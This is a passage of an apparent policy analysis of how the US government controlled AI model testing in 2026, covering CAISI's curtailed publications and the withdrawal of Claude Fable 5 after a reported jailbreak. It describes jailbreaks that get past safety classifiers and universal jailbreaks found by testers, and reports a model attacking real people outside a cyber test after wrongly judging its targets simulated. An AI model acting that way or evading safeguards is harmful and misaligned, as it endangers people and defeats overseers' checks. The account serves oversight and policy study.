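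The contract terms best explain what happened in February 2026. xAI accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected, and its agreement on classified use was reported the day before Hegseth met Amodei. Having a second supplier made it easier for the Pentagon to lose Anthropic. But the clause does not explain why the White House put Grok back on GSA's list six months earlier, when Claude was already approved with its restrictions in place. It also does not explain the ban on contractors. If the terms had been the only problem, the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the handover.

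Politics is a better explanation for those two decisions. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" when he announced the ban, and the Californian court found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. The evidence of favouritism towards Musk is weaker. The advocacy group Public Citizen alleged it in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, but Musk and Trump had quarrelled publicly in 2025, and GSA's approval of Grok seemed to stall afterwards. The email shows that the White House intervened, but not why.

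Evaluators and leaders may also have wanted opposite things from a model. GSA's team considered Grok too compliant. Hegseth wanted suppliers that would not limit what the military could do, so he might see a model that seldom refuses as an advantage. Such a model may comply just as readily with an intruder, or with instructions an enemy has hidden in a document. The Pentagon has not publicly explained how it guards against this.

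## The US testing centre under political control

In the Grok and Claude cases, leaders made choices that were hard to reconcile with what government specialists had found. Officials can also influence a decision earlier, by choosing who tests a model, who leads the testers and who sees the results. In 2026 the Trump administration did all three at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It pushed out a director after four days, gave a security agency the main role in a new set of tests, and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. No document or press report shows an official altering one of the centre's findings.

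### What the centre does

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", as Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported. A year later the same administration restricted the centre's work, citing national security.

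In autumn 2026, the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Under its 2025 instructions, the centre helps companies write voluntary security standards, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* says it also checks foreign models for hidden weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the centre since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing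 as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law either. An official can therefore ignore its findings without breaking a rule, and a president can give its work to another agency without asking Congress.

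The centre is also small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts half of a two-year government loan as well, and puts the year's funding at about $15 million. The centre has only a few dozen technical staff to test a growing number of models, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

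### An unpublished report and a four-day director

Wired reported in 2025 that the government had not published a report on a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack AI systems to find their faults. The exercise took place before Trump returned to office, so the Biden administration may share responsibility. Agencies also shelve drafts for ordinary reasons, such as weak methods or a change of priorities. Whatever the reason, the developers and buyers who might have used the results did not get them.

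Earlier that year, according to Capacity Media's summary, Wired reported that managers had given the centre's staff new instructions to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated. Managers also encouraged work that would strengthen America's position in AI. A government may reasonably set its testers' priorities, but a small team that spends a month measuring political bias has a month less to study biological weapons, and may never produce a finding about them for anyone to dispute.

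In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House made him leave after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, which Trump had banned from government work in February. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials also believed the feud with Anthropic was the reason.

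The feud is a more convincing explanation for keeping Burns out of the job than his past work at Anthropic, though no official has confirmed this publicly. It is reasonable to worry about a director overseeing tests of his old company and its rivals, but he could leave decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, so having worked for a company whose models the centre tests evidently didn't rule someone out of a senior post. The people who hired Burns also almost certainly knew about his career.

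Burns left before anyone could overrule him. The harm is more likely to fall on his successors, who have reason to wonder which findings might lose them the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job.

### The executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, alarmed the White House. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, began discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

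By May the White House had drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models for 90 days before public release. Trump postponed it hours before the planned signing, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that he was worried about American companies' ability to compete with China.

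The president signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before the models go to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A public release may follow later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer only a few days.

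The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It says nothing in the section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If a model did badly in the tests, officials could warn the developer, help choose the trusted partners or look for another law that would let them stop the release.

The order also changed who does the testing. It requires several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly lead the process, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the parties they must consult. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention CAISI.

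Testing remained with technical people. The NSA has relevant expertise, including from its 2024 review of Grok and other models. But it works mostly in secret, whereas CAISI, a civilian body, had been able to share its findings with researchers and the public.

The new tests are also narrower, because they measure only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it, but the order's early-access arrangement would not apply.

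Later in June, the administration showed that it could restrain a release without the legal power to do so. Two White House offices, including Cairncross's, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A White House official later said that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this statement with the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's newest models in June.

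The company had legal grounds to refuse the White House's request, but a developer that sells to the government and has seen Anthropic lose that business may not feel free to do so. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions about both companies.

### The halt to publication

By the week after the signing, Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order, according to the Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter. The centre continued testing models and working with other agencies. White House officials had already made it take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

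Accounts give different dates for the end of publication because they describe different events. The Journal and Transformer both date the instruction to June. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an article from 8 November, gives August as the month when Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The deleted announcement from May concerned the centre's agreements with companies and contained no test results.

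The halt was supposed to be temporary. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the new testing process, and they finished its framework at about that time. But in November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The administration could argue that it is still implementing the order because the classified tests need continual maintenance, but by that reasoning the pause would never end.

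This is suppression as defined at the start, but only partial, because officials who decide on a model can still ask CAISI what it found. The public, outside researchers, members of Congress and most buyers of AI models cannot read the assessments. Published assessments comparing Grok with its rivals, for example, would have helped small agencies that could buy Grok but had no testing team.

Rivalry inside the government may have had as much to do with the halt as secrecy did. The Journal's sources said that some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. Still others, including White House adviser David Sacks, feared that overzealous testing by anyone would slow companies down.

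OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers and receive more money. OpenAI had worked with CAISI for two years and could expect predictable tests, whereas security officials might be quicker to call a model risky and delay its launch. OpenAI's support is therefore good evidence that CAISI's tests were competent, but not that they were strict.

### A framework only the companies can read

The White House finished its testing framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. According to the AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook*, only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, may see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took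 place.

Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the reviewers found anything serious or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. British testers' figures for Astra became public within weeks of its release.

Some secrecy about tests is sensible, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them, and a list of successful attacks could help criminals. But the developers have already read the framework, so hiding it from the public does not stop them from training their models to pass. The risk of helping criminals applies to detailed results, and much less to rules about who tests what, for how long, and who hears about a failure. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that asked the White House to release the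 framework, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the documents, outsiders can't check whether officials follow their own procedure. If the framework restricts a model with a certain score to trusted partners and an official approves its release to everyone, only the government and the developer could detect this permissive override.

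### The request to keep models from British testers

In September, Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, Politico reported. A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as adding, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

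The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown software flaws can be used as a weapon, and each additional copy or account has to be protected. A government would want to fix its own networks before more people get access to such a model. But UK AISI had been testing American models before release for years, under agreements with the companies, and its staff look for the same dangers that worried the White House.

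A short delay might do little harm, because both governments can evaluate a model before it launches. UK AISI tested Astra before its release in September, and OpenAI had submitted the same model to the American review. But if the American review takes most of a month, the British testers may get the model too late for the developer to fix what they find. CAISI's staff shortage makes such delays more likely.

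Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. It is unclear whether the White House's request was the reason, because Anthropic had released the model only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

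The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, giving Google's Gemini 4 Argon as an example. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that British testers had received Mythos 5.1.

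### Answering to the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre.

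The arrangement may be older than these dates suggest. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly about six months before the October report, according to a senior Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it in June to stop publishing. His instruction would then look more like an order from someone the centre's own department had put in charge than an intrusion by a rival office.

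An informal chain of command is worse for accountability than a formal one. If a statute or a published order had placed the centre under Cairncross, Congress would know whom to question about the missing reports. Instead, the acting director can say that the White House wanted the change, and the White House can reply that the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

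The administration gives national security and co-ordination as its main reasons for controlling testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluations. Asked about the June halt, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described Trump's AI policy as "a whole-of-government effort". In October a White House official said that poor co-ordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be brought closer to where the government makes decisions about AI.

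Some people outside the government told Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios lent this view some support in July, when he told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". In June, a House committee had unanimously passed a bill that would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. But as of November the annual allocation was still $10 million.

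Critics worry that politics will influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The centre's public reports have stopped, which mutes its findings, but the critics have not pointed to a case of altered findings. In June the White House restrained two of the largest developers, so it does not always act in the industry's interest.

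The lack of evidence that anyone has altered CAISI's assessments is only mildly reassuring, because secrecy would hide an alteration. In the formaldehyde case at the Environmental Protection Agency, an earlier version of the document survived, so a critic could show that someone had erased the highest risk estimates. If an official softened a CAISI assessment today, no outsider would have either version.

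National security justifies less secrecy than the administration has imposed. It is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a testing body can publish a success rate or a general warning without helping anyone copy the attack. OpenAI did this for Astra, its most dangerous model in cybersecurity. Co-ordination is a good reason to make agencies share their results with one another, but it does not explain why they must stop sharing them with everyone else.

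### How Britain runs its institute

UK AISI is a useful comparison because it does similar work and also lacks the power to block a release. Its funding figures below are derived from two estimates. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, and Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million.

| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
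|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Unit of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | A few dozen technical staff | More than three times CAISI's total |
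| Public reports on models | Halted in June 2026 | Still appearing in October 2026 |

The British institute, UK AISI, has continued to publish even on awkward subjects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise during one of the institute's cyber tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rerunning the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI released the report in October, although it drew attention to a failure in the institute's own testing and a fault in an American company's product.

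The AI Security Institute is also close to politicians, so distance from them does not explain the difference. The institute is part of a government department, according to its website, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer treats such links as a strength because they help the institute's work reach regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. British ministers could presumably order the institute to stop publishing, as Cairncross did with CAISI. But they have more reason not to than US officials do, because Britain has no leading AI developer of its own and wants its testing to earn it a role in setting international standards.

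The institute's greater weakness is its dependence on foreign companies. It can publish findings only about models it has been able to test, and for several weeks Washington had a say in which models it could test. Narayan said he was confident of continued access, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

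## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn after government testers had cleared it

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after its public release. The order came from the Commerce Secretary, although testers in the Commerce Department had reportedly approved the model. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, and the NSA reportedly told the White House that the weakness was real. Although the order resembles a restrictive override, officials most likely acted on this new evidence before they knew how serious the weakness was, and their distrust of Anthropic made them less willing to wait.

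### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations, which use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

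These classifiers mattered a great deal because the model behind them is exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked part of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a complete working attack in 88.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At their suggestion, he then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, adding that he was worried about every leading model's hacking abilities. At least five other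 companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a White House official cited in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

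At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

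When Amodei called to say that the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend and later trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

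### How much did the jailbreak expose?

Most of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from people with a stake in how serious it was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no hacking ability unique to its new model.

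Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to list its shares. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and outsiders gave the company some support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked for help that defenders routinely need. She also said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

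Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentioned "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but no code for exploiting one. That code makes the incident harder to dismiss because Anthropic, in a later description of its classifiers, rates finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, but exploit development as high-risk and something Fable 5 is supposed to block. The company's description of the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is therefore generous.

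The comparison with weaker models shows that the researchers obtained nothing special with the jailbreak, but not whether they could have obtained more. Testing that would mean using the jailbreak on much harder tasks and seeing whether the classifiers still stopped the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials claimed the jailbreak opened the model's full hacking abilities. Neither side has published a test that would settle this.

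Officials had an interest too, because they had to justify an unprecedented order. They described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner". That was probably accurate, since Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from inventing a fault in Fable 5. But a credible report that a jailbreak exists is not evidence that the jailbreak is severe.

The best independent evidence for the officials' side predates Amazon's call. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises what Anthropic had reported about UK AISI's tests. The British testers developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. They were also making progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

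Anthropic said on 12 June that testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, had found no universal jailbreak, and had found the safeguards much more effective than those of any earlier model. These statements are consistent with the British result, since they can be true of a model that a skilled team would jailbreak given another week. But Anthropic had published the British result at launch, so that result cannot explain why officials who were content on Tuesday were alarmed by Friday.

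### What the government's testers thought

The claim that government testers had cleared the model comes from the Financial Times. Its report, republished by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, cites people close to the matter who said Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable 5 in the days before its release. The newspaper did not identify the agencies, though CAISI is the obvious candidate. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

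"Approved" may be too strong. Testing under the June executive order was voluntary, so Anthropic did not need approval and no agency could formally grant it. The testers may have examined and endorsed the safeguards, or they may just not have objected.

The NSA, by contrast, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan. After Amazon's warning, the White House asked the agency to help review the jailbreak. The NSA replied that someone could strip away the model's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). Unnamed officials said this gave them "proof". The NSA may well have been correct, but the White House had asked an agency that already wanted to restrict the model.

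Accounts of CAISI's later view differ. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. These claims could both be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing. But Anthropic was passing on praise of its own product, and the official was defending the order. CAISI could have resolved the matter with a short statement, but the White House had just told it to stop publishing.

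### Who made the decision

President Trump directed the action and Lutnick carried it out, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had led the attempt to persuade Amodei. All four were non-technical decision-makers in this matter.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions in Congress about the order. He denied that it had resulted from a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI. In the exchange as reported, he did not say that CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

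The NSA was therefore probably consulted beforehand, though only unnamed officials say so. The public record does not show whether anyone asked CAISI before the order. The official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not make clear whether the government finished them before Lutnick acted.

Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, which is enough time for experts to confirm that a jailbreak works but very little time to find out how many other tasks it works for. If the NSA said only that someone could get past the guardrails, the White House learned no more than Anthropic had admitted at launch about every model's safeguards.

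The order's legal form made it easy for the government to act without explaining why. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely basis as a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop chip makers from supplying particular Chinese customers. The department does not publish these letters, and it had never used one so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Fable 5's users reach the model over the internet and never receive a copy.

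### Did officials override their testers?

The reported clearance does not establish that Trump or Lutnick overrode anyone in the strict sense. Suppose the filter on Heron, the hypothetical model used earlier, passes a test on Tuesday, and an attack gets past the filter on Thursday. Withdrawing Heron on Friday would not contradict Tuesday's finding, because the testers had not seen that attack.

There is no public evidence that government testers examined Amazon's jailbreak, called it minor and recommended leaving the model online. If they had, the order would be an override. The advice that officials are known to have rejected came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in keeping its product on sale. The expert letter and Moussouris' assessment became public only after officials had begun to act.

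The timing suggests that new evidence prompted the order, since officials had allowed the launch and then acted within a day of Amazon's warning. A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute, and it did. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

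However, the evidence did not justify including Mythos 5 in the order. Anthropic had given that model to vetted partners without Fable 5's restrictions on hacking, so the discovery of a way around those restrictions was no reason to withdraw the partners' access. Many of these partners were using Mythos 5 to fix software flaws before attackers found them, so withdrawing it also harmed security.

Concern about who had access to Mythos explains this part of the order better. Several weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to the Washington Post report. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Semafor's *White House's export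 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to this worry. When the government first relaxed the controls, it restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

An administration official gave Axios another reason, saying that models as capable as Mythos should go through the government until its own defences were stronger. This may be a sensible policy, but it would have applied equally on 9 June, and even if Amazon had found nothing.

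### The quarrel with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the dispute made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by writing on X that every passing day proved his department had been right to throw Anthropic out.

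David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often attacked Anthropic, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). He is hardly a neutral witness, but other facts support him. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had recently helped to bring Anthropic back into talks with the White House. The government also lifted these controls after less than three weeks, while its efforts to keep Claude out of the Pentagon continued for months. It would probably have kept the controls longer if it had been trying to destroy the company.

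The quarrel probably mattered less directly, by making officials less willing to believe Amodei when he called the jailbreak minor. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and Sacks said it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Sacks also claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused and had received no details of what to fix.

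Anthropic had spent months warning that models like this one were too dangerous for general release, so officials may have thought it hypocritical of the company to play down a weakness in the safeguards. But the government could have tested the factual claim that weaker models could do the same, whatever it thought of Amodei.

There is a good case for a short precautionary pause. A few days without Fable 5 would have cost customers money, whereas an attack on a hospital or bank might have done irreversible damage. This supports asking for a pause, with stated reasons, while testers measure the jailbreak, but not withholding the details from the only company that could fix it.

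### How the government treated OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout, although its safeguards had failed more clearly. According to CNAS, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April. If a jailbreak was enough to justify withdrawing a model, GPT-5.5 should have been withdrawn before Claude Fable 5.

Officials replied that other models were less dangerous because they had not reached Mythos's level. Test results support this. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on its expert-level hacking tasks. Anthropic reported that in a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos 5 reached 78 per cent of the milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 34 per cent. A complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore be worse than one of GPT-5.5's. But the officials' argument also depends on whether Amazon's jailbreak could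 reach those stronger abilities, and there is no public evidence that it could.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions the request alongside Fable 5's return. GPT-5.6 was still on hold on 3 July, two days after Fable 5 returned. A source told Axios that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with the government and had not been able to follow Anthropic's negotiations.

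| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness reported at the time | A jailbreak of disputed severity | A universal jailbreak | None made public |
| Government action | Binding order, three days after release | None reported | Request to limit the rollout, before general release |
| Result | Offline until 1 July | Stayed on the market | Still on hold on 3 July |

The GPT-5.6 request is evidence that the administration was not merely punishing Anthropic, because the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. But it treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI could discuss the problem before launch and did not have to withdraw a product from customers.

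OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a company that hesitated. One person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime, because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. Kessler similarly told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models.

The request to OpenAI is harder to assess than the order against Anthropic in one respect. Outsiders can debate Amazon's jailbreak, but they have no published finding on GPT-5.6, so they cannot tell whether the White House followed or ignored one.

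### Two proposals for measuring severity

Anthropic and the government agreed that a jailbreak existed but had no common scale for its severity. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

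The level depends on four scores. "Capability gain" is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. "Breadth" is the number of different attacks it helps with. "Ease of weaponization" is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack, and "discoverability" is how easily an attacker could obtain it. The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

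Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This rule keeps officials from panicking about abilities that are already widely available, but it has the same weakness as the competitor clauses in company safety frameworks. Once one developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak that exposes the same abilities in any other developer's model scores zero because it adds nothing new. Anthropic also wrote the scale after an incident that would score zero by the company's own account of the facts. The scale will be most useful for the next incident, when nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

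CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also uses four criteria, but it would have CAISI and the NSA run the assessment rather than the developer. They would reproduce the jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response to match the risk. The options for the model itself range from fixing the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with wider safeguard changes and user identity checks in between.

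The table applies the CNAS criteria to the Fable 5 jailbreak. CNAS gives no formula for turning the answers into a response, so the last row is a judgement.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Universality: how many kinds of request does it work for? | A narrow set | The full range of hacking tasks |
| Depth: does it work in one exchange or throughout a long task? | Not established | Throughout long tasks, if the model's "full" abilities were open |
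| Unlocks: how dangerous is what it provides? | Weaker models already provide it | Hacking help at the level of Mythos |
| Diffusion: how many people can use it? | A few expert teams | A few expert teams, at Amazon and five other companies |
| Suitable response | Fix the jailbreak and leave the model online | Cut off public access until a fix works |

The third criterion is decisive, and testers could have checked it directly. For example, they could have given the jailbroken Fable 5 twenty hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and GPT-5.5 cannot. If Fable 5 had completed none, a fix would have been enough. If it had completed fifteen, officials would have had a strong case for taking it offline, and Anthropic would have struggled to call the problem minor.

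Based on the public evidence, the CNAS approach would have meant fixing the jailbreak and leaving Fable 5 online while the tests continued. It would have given no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Anthropic's later choices support the same conclusion. In September it released Fable 5.1, which it designed to allow some searching for software flaws, the kind of work at the centre of Amazon's report.

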